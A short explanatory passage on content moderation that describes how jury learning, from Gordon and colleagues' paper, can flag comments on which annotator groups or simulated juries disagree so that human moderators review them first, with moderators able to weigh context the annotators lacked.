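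Passing a comment to a person makes most sense when the rules disagree. The wheelchair users' average is 2.4 points higher than the other annotators', so this comment would qualify for human review. In jury learning, a platform could instead pass on comments on which the 100 juries disagree. The imaginary network owner in Gordon and colleagues' paper eventually uses the system in a similar way, to decide which comments human moderators should see first.

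The moderator still has to decide, and brings their own background to the decision. But they can look for facts the annotators never had, such as whether the commenter is the brother of the woman the comment is about, and whether she thanked him or asked him to stop.
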